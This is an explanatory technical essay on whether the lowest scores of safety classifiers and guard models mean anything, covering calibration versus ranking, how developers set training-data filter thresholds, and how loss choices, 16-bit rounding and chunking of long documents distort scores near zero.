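# Whether the lowest scores of safety classifiers carry meaning

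## Scores, rankings and probabilities

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text or an image from 0 to 1, with higher scores for items that are more likely to be harmful. Chatbot companies run these classifiers on users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Developers of AI models also run them on the data they plan to train on, and remove every item that scores above a chosen threshold. Many of these data filters use a threshold very close to zero.

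That depends heavily on the low tail, the scores near zero (here mostly below 0.01) where most harmless items lie. Few people have any intuition for scores this low. A score of 0.9 is plainly a warning, but it is much less clear whether 0.002 differs from 0.0002 in any way that matters, or whether 0.002 means that two in a thousand items with that score are harmful.

### From labelled examples to a score

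A classifier learns from labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one. OpenAI defined categories of unwanted content (sexual, hateful, violent and so on), wrote instructions for the labellers and checked the quality of the labels. Because harmful items are rare and random sampling finds few of them, it also used active learning, in which the partly trained classifier helps pick the next items to label. Training sets have since become very large. The guard model in *Shieldstral* (2026), a language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, learned from about 54.1 million yes-or-no examples.

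Training minimizes a penalty called log loss, or cross-entropy. If the classifier gives a document the score p, the penalty is −ln p when the document is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. If a thousand documents look identical to the classifier and one of them is harmful, it has to give them all the same score, and the total penalty is smallest when that score is 0.001. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains that log loss belongs to a family of penalties that are lowest, on average, only when the score equals the true probability. This is the main reason to hope that a score is a probability. The argument assumes that the classifier reaches the minimum and that the items it meets later resemble those it learned from, but a developer can't count on either.

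The classifier first computes log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and then converts them to a score between 0 and 1 using p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Log-odds of 0 give a score of 0.5. Log-odds of −2.2 give 0.1, −4.6 give 0.01, −6.9 give 0.001 and −9.2 give 0.0001, so each further zero after the decimal point corresponds to a drop of about 2.3 in the log-odds.

A guard model's log-odds come from two words. The Shieldstral model reads a question about a document ("Does this content promote violence?") and computes one value for the answer "yes" (z_yes) and another for "no" (z_no). Its score is e^(z_yes)/(e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)), so the log-odds are z_yes − z_no. A score of 0.0001 means that z_yes is 9.2 lower than z_no. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a variant that first adds up the probabilities of different spellings of "yes" and "no" among the model's most likely next words.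 Neither formula includes how often documents of this kind turn out to be harmful, so any match between the score and that frequency must come from training.

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free moderation service, includes a complete result for one frame of a war film. The model returns thirteen scores, one for each category of harm. Violence gets 0.86 and graphic violence 0.38. Self-harm gets 0.0011, and instructions for self-harm 0.00000007, which is −16.4 in log-odds. The largest score is more than ten million times the smallest.

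The guide defines each score as the model's "confidence" that the input belongs in the category, and warns developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model. In the DeepLearning.AI forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a user quoted OpenAI's documentation as saying that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Some of the low scores may not be assessments at all. The guide says that an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the categories that cover only text, such as harassment. Yet the war-film example has a harassment score of 0.0012, with an empty list of the inputs that this score applies to.

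### Order, ratio and frequency

Suppose document A scores 0.001 and document B scores 0.0001. A reader could interpret these scores in three ways. If only their order is meaningful, documents like A are harmful more often than documents like B. If their ratio is also meaningful, documents like A are harmful ten times as often. If the scores are absolute frequencies, one in 1,000 documents like A is harmful, and one in 10,000 like B. Each interpretation implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it.

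Two simple distortions show why. The first is to halve all the log-odds that a classifier produces. This preserves the ranking, meaning the order of the documents by score, but it turns a score of 0.0001 into 0.0099 and a score of 0.01 into 0.091, so a ratio of one hundred shrinks to about nine. The second comes from training. Harmful examples are scarce, so developers often repeat them in the training data to balance the classes, as Shieldstral's developers did. If each harmful example appears ten times and training otherwise goes ideally, the classifier learns odds that are ten times too high. Documents of which one in 10,000 is harmful then score about 0.001, and documents of which one in 100,000 is harmful score about 0.0001. The ratios between low scores remain almost exactly right, but each low score is about ten times the true frequency.

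How much of this matters depends on how the scores are used. If a filter removes the 5% of documents with the highest scores, the scores only have to rank documents correctly near the cutoff. The order within the removed documents, or within the kept ones, makes no difference. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* about allocating scarce resources such as medical care, where a person's exact rank is irrelevant once they are selected. A team that can inspect a few thousand of the kept documents, and wants to divide its effort in proportion to risk, needs to know how many times riskier one document is than another.

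Adding up the scores of everything a filter kept gives a reliable estimate of the remaining harmful material only if the scores match actual frequencies. A score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of such items are positive. For this reason, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, call it naive to add up scores as if they were probabilities or to count the items above a threshold.

Frequencies also matter when someone sets a threshold by weighing false alarms against misses. Silva Filho and colleagues define the best threshold as the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from one false alarm and one miss. If letting a harmful document through is 999 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001. This is the most principled argument for a very low threshold, and it works only if the scores are true frequencies. If the scores are ten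 times too high, a threshold of 0.001 removes documents even when only one in 10,000 of them is harmful, which treats a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### One collection, one threshold

Take a collection of 1,000,000 documents of which 1,000 are harmful. The share of harmful items in a collection is its base rate, here 0.1%. A filter with a threshold of 0.01 might divide the documents like this (the numbers are invented):

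| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.01 (removed) | 900 | 49,100 | 50,000 |
| Score below 0.01 (kept) | 100 | 949,900 | 950,000 |
| Whole collection | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all harmful items that the filter removes: 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The elusion rate is the share of items below the threshold that are harmful: 100 of 950,000, or about one in 9,500. The term comes from electronic discovery, the search for relevant documents in lawsuits. Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn against quoting it alone in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. They imagine a review that labels every document irrelevant in a collection where 1% are relevant. The review finds nothing, yet its elusion rate is 1%, which looks impressive. In the collection above, a filter that removed nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.1%,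 or one in 1,000. The achievement of the filter in the table is to lower that rate to about one in 9,500, and it also removed 49,100 harmless documents in doing so.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often items are harmful. In the notation of Silva Filho and colleagues, this means P(harmful | score = s) = s for every s, so one in a hundred items scored 0.01 is harmful. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where only a long run of days with an 80% forecast of rain can show whether that forecast is right.

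A classifier can rank documents perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the classifier in the table were replaced with one that gives every harmful document 0.009 and every harmless one 0.008. A threshold of 0.0085 would then remove all 1,000 harmful documents and nothing else. But the scores would not match the actual frequency of harm. Every document scored 0.009 would be harmful, whereas calibrated scores would mean that only nine in a thousand were. The scores would also add up to about 8,000 expected harmful documents in a collection that holds 1,000. A filter that kept the old threshold of 0.01 would let everything through.

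A classifier that gives every document the base rate, 0.001, is perfectly calibrated, and its scores add up to exactly 1,000. But it doesn't rank the documents at all, so using it to pick 5% of them for removal would amount to picking at random and would catch about 50 of the harmful ones. Its log loss is still lower than the perfect ranker's, averaging 0.0079 per document against 0.0127. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can filter.

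Petersen and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to argue that calibration and ranking ability are fully independent. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking, though. Recalibration, a function fitted after training that maps raw scores to probabilities, could turn 0.009 into 1 and 0.008 into 0, which would make the perfect ranker perfectly calibrated, but it cannot give ranking ability to a classifier that scores everything the same. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general rule that order-preserving recalibration based on the score alone cannot add ranking ability that the model lacks. The same comparison of classifiers found that logistic regression and support vector machines, two older and widely used techniques, gave well-calibrated probabilities but came only 15th to 17th in ranking.

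Calibration also depends on both the classifier and the collection. Suppose the next million documents contain 100 harmful ones, and the classifier scores harmful and harmless documents just as before. Recall stays at 90% and the ranking is just as good. The elusion rate drops to about one in 95,000, and the share of harmful documents at each low score also drops roughly tenfold, so low scores that were right for the old collection are now about ten times too high. In practice the documents change too. Wu and Resnick point to Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and that researchers have since applied to Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

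### Far from the usual test

Developers mostly test safety classifiers at thresholds well above the lowest scores. Shieldstral classifies a document as harmful if it scores above 0.5, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes 0.5 as the customary threshold for guard models. The paper also tested other thresholds and found that two fine-tuned guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, achieved their best F1 (a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful) at around 0.1. In log-odds, 0.1 is 2.2 units below 0.5, and a score of 0.0001 is another 7 units lower.

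Even within the range that benchmarks cover, classifier scores are unreliable as estimates of frequency. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest guard models at telling safe content from unsafe, yet give less reliable confidence estimates. The best-calibrated model in that comparison, LLaDA-Guard, still had an average gap of 0.0875 between stated confidence and observed frequency. An average gap that large cannot show whether a score of 0.001 is accurate. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports a cruder test, in which researchers gave guard models a blank space and then the single word "unsafe". Many models confidently classified the space as safe and the word as unsafe, though the word is harmless without context.

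Good overall ranking doesn't guarantee good ranking among the lowest scores either. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the 100 missed documents in the table were scattered at random among the 949,900 harmless ones below the 0.01 threshold, and the order above it were perfect, the classifier would still reach about 95% on this measure.

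There are two questions about items that score 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001: does the share of harmful items fall from each level to the next, and is it anywhere near the one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand that the scores imply? A classifier could rank the items correctly and still get the frequencies badly wrong, and a filter that removes a fixed percentage of the data would work just as well, because it uses only the ranking.

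## Where data filters set their thresholds

Developers have filtered training data at thresholds as low as 0.0004 and as high as 0.98. These values depend heavily on how each team picked its threshold and on how its classifier's scores are distributed, so a lower threshold does not necessarily mean a stricter filter.

Some of the filters in the table below target knowledge of weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text about biological threats. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for such knowledge.

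Other filters target toxic language or explicit images. One toxicity filter comes from *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model from Switzerland. Three studies used Perspective API: *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Dolma and the Common Pile, two large open text collections, have their own toxicity filters. The filters for explicit images come from *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* and *WebCode2M* (2024), a dataset of webpage designs.

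| Dataset or filter | Classifier | Threshold | Share removed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Two small text classifiers, for hate and explicit content | 0.0004 in a trial, 0.4 in the release | 29–35% of sentences in the trial, 5.5–7.3% in the release | The higher threshold left enough text for three trillion tokens (word fragments) |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.0105 | About 5% of the data for the last training stage | Little tuning, to avoid overfitting |
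| *WebCode2M* | Public detector of explicit images | 0.04 | – | Best results in a manual review |
| C4 web text, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* | Perspective API | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | – | To test filtering during all of training |
| DataComp, Gadre and colleagues | Detoxify for captions, a second classifier for images | 0.1 for both | About 19% of image-caption pairs | Good coverage; lower thresholds raised false alarms |
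| Common Pile | Two small toxicity classifiers | 0.1 | – | To reduce toxic or inappropriate text |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | LAION's image classifier | 0.1, then 0.98 | – | Stability AI calls 0.1 "conservative" |
| C4 web text, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* | Perspective API | Five values from 0.3 to 0.95 | – | To measure the effect of each |
| *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* | Perspective API | 0.5 | 4.14% of samples, replaced with non-toxic ones | A baseline for another method |
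| Anthropic's weapons filter, Chen and colleagues | Small fine-tuned language model | 0.939 | – | Trade-off between safety and usefulness |
| *Apertus* | One toxicity classifier per language | No fixed score | 5% of documents in each of nine languages | A quota |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Classifier for medical text | No fixed score | 20% of tokens | A quota |

### Filters that cut at 0.1

DataComp is a collection of captioned web images that researchers use to compare ways of selecting training data. Gadre and colleagues scored its captions with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores text separately in seven categories, such as insults, threats and sexually explicit language. They discarded a caption and its image if any of the seven scores exceeded 0.1. They had no correct labels to test against, so they spot-checked captions from a random sample of one million at several thresholds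 and judged that 0.1 gave good coverage. Some explicit captions still scored below 0.1, and the classifier performed poorly on acronyms, innuendo and multilingual text. Lowering the threshold caused many more false alarms.

DataComp's counts show that many captions score between 0.01 and 0.1. Detoxify flags 1.4% of the million captions as insults at a threshold of 0.1, and 35.0% at 0.01. For obscenity the share rises from 0.8% to 33.4%, while for sexually explicit language it only doubles, from 1.0% to 2.0%. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore have removed at least a third of DataComp's data.

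The extra false alarms don't prove that the low scores are meaningless. If Detoxify were perfectly calibrated, between 1% and 10% of the captions scoring from 0.01 to 0.1 for insults would be insults, so at least nine in ten of the extra captions removed would still be harmless.

To filter images, the DataComp team retrained a classifier made by LAION, a nonprofit that publishes large image datasets. The team compared it with SafeSearch, Google's commercial detector of explicit images, on 40,000 random images. SafeSearch flagged 3.5% of them. The retrained classifier flagged 7.2% at a threshold of 0.3 and 14.4% at 0.1. The team chose 0.1 because that threshold caught most of the images SafeSearch flagged. The caption and image filters together reduced 16.8 billion image-caption pairs to about 13.6 billion.

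LAION's original classifier was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images in LAION's own test. Developers have used it at very different thresholds. LAION recommends 0.5, which *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) calls "conservative". Stability AI uses the same word for the threshold of 0.1 with which it filtered the training images of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it raised the threshold to 0.98, which removes only the images that the classifier scores as almost certainly explicit. *WebCode2M* also calls its threshold of 0.04 "conservative", but it used a different detector.

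Even a very low threshold on an image classifier's score can also miss hateful captions, because the classifier scores only the image. Birhane and colleagues ran a separate hate-speech classifier on the captions in a LAION dataset. It rated about 6% of captions as likely hateful when the image scored 0.5 or more, and 0.24% when the image scored below 0.5. Some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive images. Birhane and colleagues would rather have publishers release the raw scores and let users choose their own thresholds, since a model that illustrates children's stories needs a stricter filter than one that makes stock photos.

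The Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed text, has a toxicity threshold of 0.1 for 12 of the 29 sources in its list of settings. The filter almost certainly removes documents that score above 0.1. Every threshold in the list has a "greater than" sign, which for most filters marks the documents to keep, such as those with an English-language score above 0.5. But if the toxicity filter worked that way, it would keep only the toxic documents. All the filtering combined also removed only 2.7% of the collection's court opinions, which would be very unlikely if an opinion needed a toxicity score above 0.1 to stay in.

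The Common Pile's text-quality filter removes web pages that score below 0.0001. High scores indicate good text, so this threshold is very lenient and removes only pages rated almost certainly bad. The same threshold would be extremely strict on a toxicity classifier, where high scores indicate toxic text, since it would remove every page that scored above 0.0001.

*CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool, an open-source library for preparing training data. In its example settings, a text passes if its highest Detoxify score is below 0.1 and fails if that score is above 0.5, and a language model judges everything in between. The paper advises raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social-science text, which often discusses sensitive topics without being toxic. Under the example settings, a harmful text whose highest score is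 0.05 passes without being checked by the language model.

### A threshold chosen by training models

Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 came from a different kind of test. Chen and colleagues built several classifiers and tested them on synthetic documents in which a language model answered either harmless science questions or questions about weapons. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, to classify the documents gave the best F1, 0.96, but was too expensive for a whole training corpus. They used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which reached 0.94.

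They then removed the documents that scored above a given threshold, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered documents. They repeated this at different thresholds to measure how much dangerous knowledge and useful ability each one removed. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores on harmless tests, including science, mathematics, code and prose, did not drop significantly.

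Chen and colleagues judged the threshold by the models it produced, so 0.939 doesn't need to be meaningful as a probability. They also caution against choosing a filter by its test scores. The prompted classifier had done best on the synthetic documents, but when they added it as a second step, the filter no longer reduced weapons knowledge and slightly raised it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

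### Costs, recall targets and quotas

Developers tend to choose low thresholds by weighing the consequences of errors, setting a target for recall, or fixing the share of data to remove.

Weighing costs means applying the rule that Silva Filho and colleagues give, which takes only a few steps to derive. Call the cost of a false alarm (losing a harmless document) c_FP and the cost of a miss (keeping a harmful one) c_FN. Suppose a document has probability p of being harmful. Removing it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and keeping it costs p × c_FN. Removal is cheaper when p × c_FN is larger than (1 − p) × c_FP, which rearranges to

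p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Losing a harmless document matters little when there are billions to choose from, so a data filter should use a low threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* uses thresholds of 0.05 to 0.2 for its own data filters but gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the advisable range for content moderation, where a false alarm silences a person.

For a threshold t to be right under this rule, a miss must be (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. That is 9 times as bad at a threshold of 0.1, 94 times at 0.0105 and about 2,500 times at 0.0004.

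If the scores were calibrated probabilities, high thresholds would imply implausible trade-offs. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 would imply that losing one harmless document is about 15 times as bad as keeping one about weapons. Stability AI would have gone from treating a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm to treating a false alarm as 49 times as bad as a miss, a 441-fold change between two versions of the same product. The scores are much more likely to be uncalibrated, in which case readers cannot infer from a threshold how a developer weighs the two errors.

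Another weakness of the rule for training data is that it evaluates each document separately. If ten documents explain the same dangerous procedure, removing nine may achieve little.

Setting a threshold by a recall target doesn't require calibrated scores. A developer scores, say, 1,000 documents labelled harmful and sets the threshold so that only ten score below it. The filter then catches 99% of the test documents, whatever the scores mean. But the ten lowest-scoring documents determine the threshold, so a handful of unusual or mislabelled ones can lower it a lot. The target also doesn't limit how many harmless documents the filter removes, and the 99% rate carries over to the real data only if the harmful documents there resemble those in the test.

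A quota is the simplest of the three procedures. The filter sorts the documents by score and removes a fixed share from the top, so the threshold is the score of the last document removed. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents with the highest medical scores until they had taken out 20% of all tokens, and they note that a deeper cut removes more useful text along with the medical text. When most documents score close to zero, even the top 5% can include scores around 0.01. This procedure typically produces uneven thresholds such as 0.0105.

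*Apertus* used a quota, removing the 5% of web documents that scored highest for toxicity in each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish. Its developers trained a separate classifier for each language on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. The distribution of scores differed between languages, so a single threshold would have removed a different share of documents in each. With a quota, the developers did not have to decide what a particular score meant in each language or whether it meant the same in another.

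A quota requires only that the classifier rank documents correctly, mainly near the cutoff. Its weakness is that the share removed does not depend on the share that is harmful. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four-fifths of what a 5% quota removes is harmless. If 10% are toxic, the same quota leaves in at least half of the toxic documents.

### The same number on two classifiers

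A threshold of 0.1 can be far stricter on one classifier than on another. In DataComp, 3.6% of captions exceeded 0.1 on Detoxify's general toxicity score, while 14.4% of images exceeded 0.1 on the image classifier. Very different thresholds can also remove similar shares of data. *Deep Ignorance* removed about 5% of one collection with a threshold of 0.0105, and *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* removed 4.14% of another with a threshold of 0.5.

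Part of the difference comes from the training data. The DataComp image classifier was trained on 682,000 images, roughly half of them explicit, whereas SafeSearch flagged only 3.5% of random web images. If 3.5% is the true share and training was otherwise ideal, the classifier's odds are about 28 times too high for web images. A web image that scores 0.1 then has about a 0.4% chance of being explicit, so a threshold of 0.1 is as strict as a threshold of 0.004 on a classifier calibrated for the web.

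Scores on a whole-number scale have the same problem. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a Hindi text collection, set aside documents with a toxicity score of 4 or more, about 0.6% of the total. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats documents with a safety score of 3 or more as harmful, 4.7% of the total, and labels them instead of removing them. Even the classifier's highest scores were poor guides to severity. Of 975 documents it had rated severe, a check confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source code.

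A fair comparison of classifiers has to hold constant something other than the threshold, such as the share of text flagged. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online comments, first runs each toxicity classifier at its usual threshold, which is 0.6 for two versions of Detoxify and 0.5 for another model. It then resets the thresholds so that every classifier flags the same share of the comments as the reference labels mark as toxic. Published descriptions of data filters rarely give enough information for this kind of comparison. Anthropic's account gives a threshold but not the share of data removed, and the Apertus report gives a share but no threshold.

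## How a classifier produces a very low score

A web page about repotting tomatoes might get a score of 0.0004. The classifier splits the text into tokens, computes log-odds of about −7.8 from them and converts the log-odds to the score. If the page is long, the filter may also have to combine the scores of several pieces. How much we can infer about the page from its score depends mostly on the classifier's training, but rounding and the handling of long documents can erase information that the classifier learned.

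### The push towards zero

Training changes a network in small steps that lower the log loss, and each document's influence on a step depends on how steep its loss is. Write y for a document's label, 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless. The loss is then −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to the score p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to the log-odds z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

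slope of the loss with respect to z = p − y.

The push on a document's log-odds equals the gap between its score and its label. A harmless document that scores 0.5 gets a downward push of 0.5. At a score of 0.001, the push is 0.001, which is 500 times weaker. Lowering the score further to 0.0001 would reduce the log loss by only 0.0009 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

Very low scores therefore form slowly. If each document's log-odds moved independently, at a speed proportional to the push, a score would take about nine times as long to fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 as from 0.5 to 0.001. Real training is messier, because each step changes many documents' scores at once and common training algorithms rescale the pushes.

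Harmful documents push the score up. A harmful document has a loss of 6.9 nats at a score of 0.001 and 9.2 nats at 0.0001, and its upward push is close to 1 in both cases. Suppose one of 2,500 identical-looking training documents is harmful. At a score of 0.0004, the harmless ones push down by 0.9996 in total and the harmful one pushes up by the same amount, so the score settles at the true frequency of harmful documents in the group.

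If none of the 2,500 examples is harmful, no such balance exists. The score keeps falling slowly until training ends or weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small) stops it. The tomato page's 0.0004 would then mostly reflect how long the developers trained the classifier. Two documents can have the same low score even though harmful examples kept only one of the scores from falling further.

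Training sets seldom contain enough examples to estimate scores this low accurately. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* learned from 67,517 documents with biothreat-related knowledge and 130,667 without it. Measuring a frequency of one in 10,000 requires about 10,000 similar documents for every harmful one, so the harmless documents in that set could fill about 13 such groups.

Developers also tend to choose examples with scores near 0.5 for labelling. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google built a family of guard models. To choose examples for labelling, Google scored candidates with an earlier model and favoured those closest to 0.5. It also kept 10% of the examples the earlier model was confident about, in case that model was wrong. *Granite Guardian* describes a round of labelling that used 1,000 examples with scores near 0.5. This is an efficient way to improve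 decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it leaves few labelled examples with very low scores.

Yes-or-no labels also don't record severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) compared guard models' scores with severity ratings for unsafe responses. For two of the models, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, the average probability of "unsafe" did not rise steadily with severity. A document that scores 0.0004 is not necessarily a milder case than one that scores 0.004.

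### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing, a common change to the loss, gives harmless documents much higher scores. It replaces the labels 0 and 1 with targets such as 0.05 and 0.95. With these targets, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 0.05 for a harmless document, so training raises the tomato page's score from 0.0004 towards 0.05.

Focal loss reduces the weight of documents that the classifier already gets right. For a harmless document, it multiplies the log loss by p^γ, where γ is usually 2. The gradient with respect to the logit is about a hundred million times smaller at a score of 0.001 than at 0.5, compared with 500 times smaller under ordinary log loss. As a result, the scores of harmless documents almost stop falling long before they reach 0.001.

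The table shows the score that minimizes each loss for a group of identical-looking documents.

| Share that is harmful | Log loss | Label smoothing (0.05 and 0.95) | Focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0509 | 0.073 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 | 0.034 |

All three losses preserve the order of the scores in theory, but label smoothing makes it very fragile. Going from a probability of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lowers the log-odds by 2.3 under log loss, about 0.8 under focal loss, and only 0.017 under label smoothing, where a small error in the network's output can reverse the order. A threshold of 0.01 would also remove nearly everything if a classifier trained with label smoothing came close to its targets, which is another reason that thresholds do not transfer between classifiers.

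### From two words to a number

A guard model has to turn the probabilities of its possible answers into a score, and developers do this differently. Zeng and colleagues use

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α),

where LL is the logarithm of a word's probability. The setting T divides the log-odds, so T = 2 halves them. A positive α puts a floor under the scores. With T = 1 and α = 0.01, no document can score below about 0.0098, however harmless it is. The developers used T = 1 and α = 0 in their own tests, which leaves the tail intact. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) keeps the formula for images.

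Other guard models compute the score from the probability of a single word. *TWGuard* (2026) describes one for Taiwanese users that answers "safe" or "unsafe". When the answer is "safe", the score is one minus the probability of that word, so the probability of every other word counts as evidence of harm. Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.999, "unsafe" 0.0001, and spreads the remaining 0.0009 over odd spellings and stray symbols. The score is then 0.001, but comparing only "safe" and "unsafe" would give 0.0001. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses that comparison, as Shieldstral does.

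The example code for IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.1 2B* (2024) searches for the answers "Yes" and "No" only among the 20 most likely next words, and gives a missing answer a probability of 10^−50. The final step uses 32-bit numbers, which cannot hold a value that small, so every document for which "No" is in the top 20 and "Yes" is not gets the same score of exactly 0. The code then prints the score to three decimals, so the tomato page's 0.0004 also appears as 0.000. IBM's example code for version 3.3 returns only "yes" or "no", so users get no low scores from it.

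### Rounding near one and near zero

Large models usually compute with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so representable numbers are much closer together near zero than near one. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.0039 apart in bfloat16 and 0.0005 apart in float16, the two common 16-bit formats. Near 0.0004, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.000002 apart.

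A 16-bit format can therefore hold a harm probability of 0.0004 quite accurately, but it can't hold the matching safe probability of 0.9996. Bfloat16 rounds that to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a harm score of 0. The table shows the effect on four scores.

| Exact harm score | One minus a "safe" probability in bfloat16 | One minus a "safe" probability in float16 | Exact score printed to three decimals |
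|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.000 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |
| 0.003 | 0.0039 | 0.0029 | 0.003 |

In bfloat16, every document with an exact score below about 0.002 gets a score of 0. No threshold can separate these documents from one another, and if a quota includes only some of them, the choice is arbitrary.

*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured such ties in search models, which score how relevant a text is to a query. One of the models, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, turns two values into a score much as a guard model does. Among the top 1,000 texts for a query, it produced on average 999 different scores in 32-bit arithmetic (float32), 713 in float16 and 444 in bfloat16. On one dataset, the order of tied texts alone could change a standard measure of ranking quality by 25.6 points out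 of 100 in bfloat16.

The proposed remedy, converting the model's last values to float32 before computing the score, cut that variation to 1.1 points. It adds almost no overhead, but it cannot restore digits already lost in the model, and the number of different scores among the top 1,000 rose only from 444 to 484. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a guard model's values for "yes" and "no" both lie in that range, its log-odds are multiples of 0.125, which leaves about 37 possible scores between 0.0001 and 0.01.

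Rounding can also affect the loss. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025) describes converting GPT-2, an older language model, to low-precision formats. Some word probabilities became 0, which made the average loss infinite. Storing the probabilities and losses in full precision was enough to fix this.

Even without exact ties, a change of hardware or number format can move documents across a threshold. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) used language models to classify records about people, such as survey answers on income and employment. All 204,204 decisions were the same in float32 as in 64-bit arithmetic. TF32, a faster and coarser format, changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, and only 38% of the affected records changed on both chips. An 8-bit setup, which also changed the weights and the software, had a much larger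 effect on a second model. On one task, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%.

Zhang and Chu point out that numerical error can change a decision only if it is larger than the distance between the score and the threshold. A data filter with a threshold in the low tail can be especially vulnerable to such changes, because most documents score there. *Deep Ignorance* trained its classifier entirely in float32, which at least avoided coarse rounding during training.

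### Long documents

Classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once. A common solution, which *Deep Ignorance* also uses, is to split a long document into chunks and remove the document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. Suppose a harmless chunk exceeds the threshold 0.1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the rule removes a harmless document of 100 chunks with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. Chunks of the same document resemble each other, so the true rate probably lies between 0.1% and 9.5%. The rule therefore removes long harmless documents more often than short ones.

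The highest chunk score is also a poor estimate of the probability that the whole document is harmful. If each of a document's 100 chunks scores 0.0004, the document scores 0.0004 too. But if each chunk has a 0.04% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is 3.9%. The same problem arises when a filter takes the highest score over several types of harm, as Zeng and colleagues do to reach an overall verdict.

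Averaging has the opposite fault. If one chunk scores 0.9 and the other 99 score 0.0004, the average is 0.0094, just below the threshold of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter would keep the document even though one chunk is very probably harmful.

Short passages in training data can matter a great deal. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They propose scoring and filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. In their tests with medical text as the unwanted material, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

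Scores for individual tokens again need a rule for combining them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard model that updates its score after each token of a chatbot's answer. The system stops an answer after one very high score or two moderately high ones in a row, because a single threshold reacts to isolated spikes and a rule that waits for a long run of high scores misses short harmful answers.

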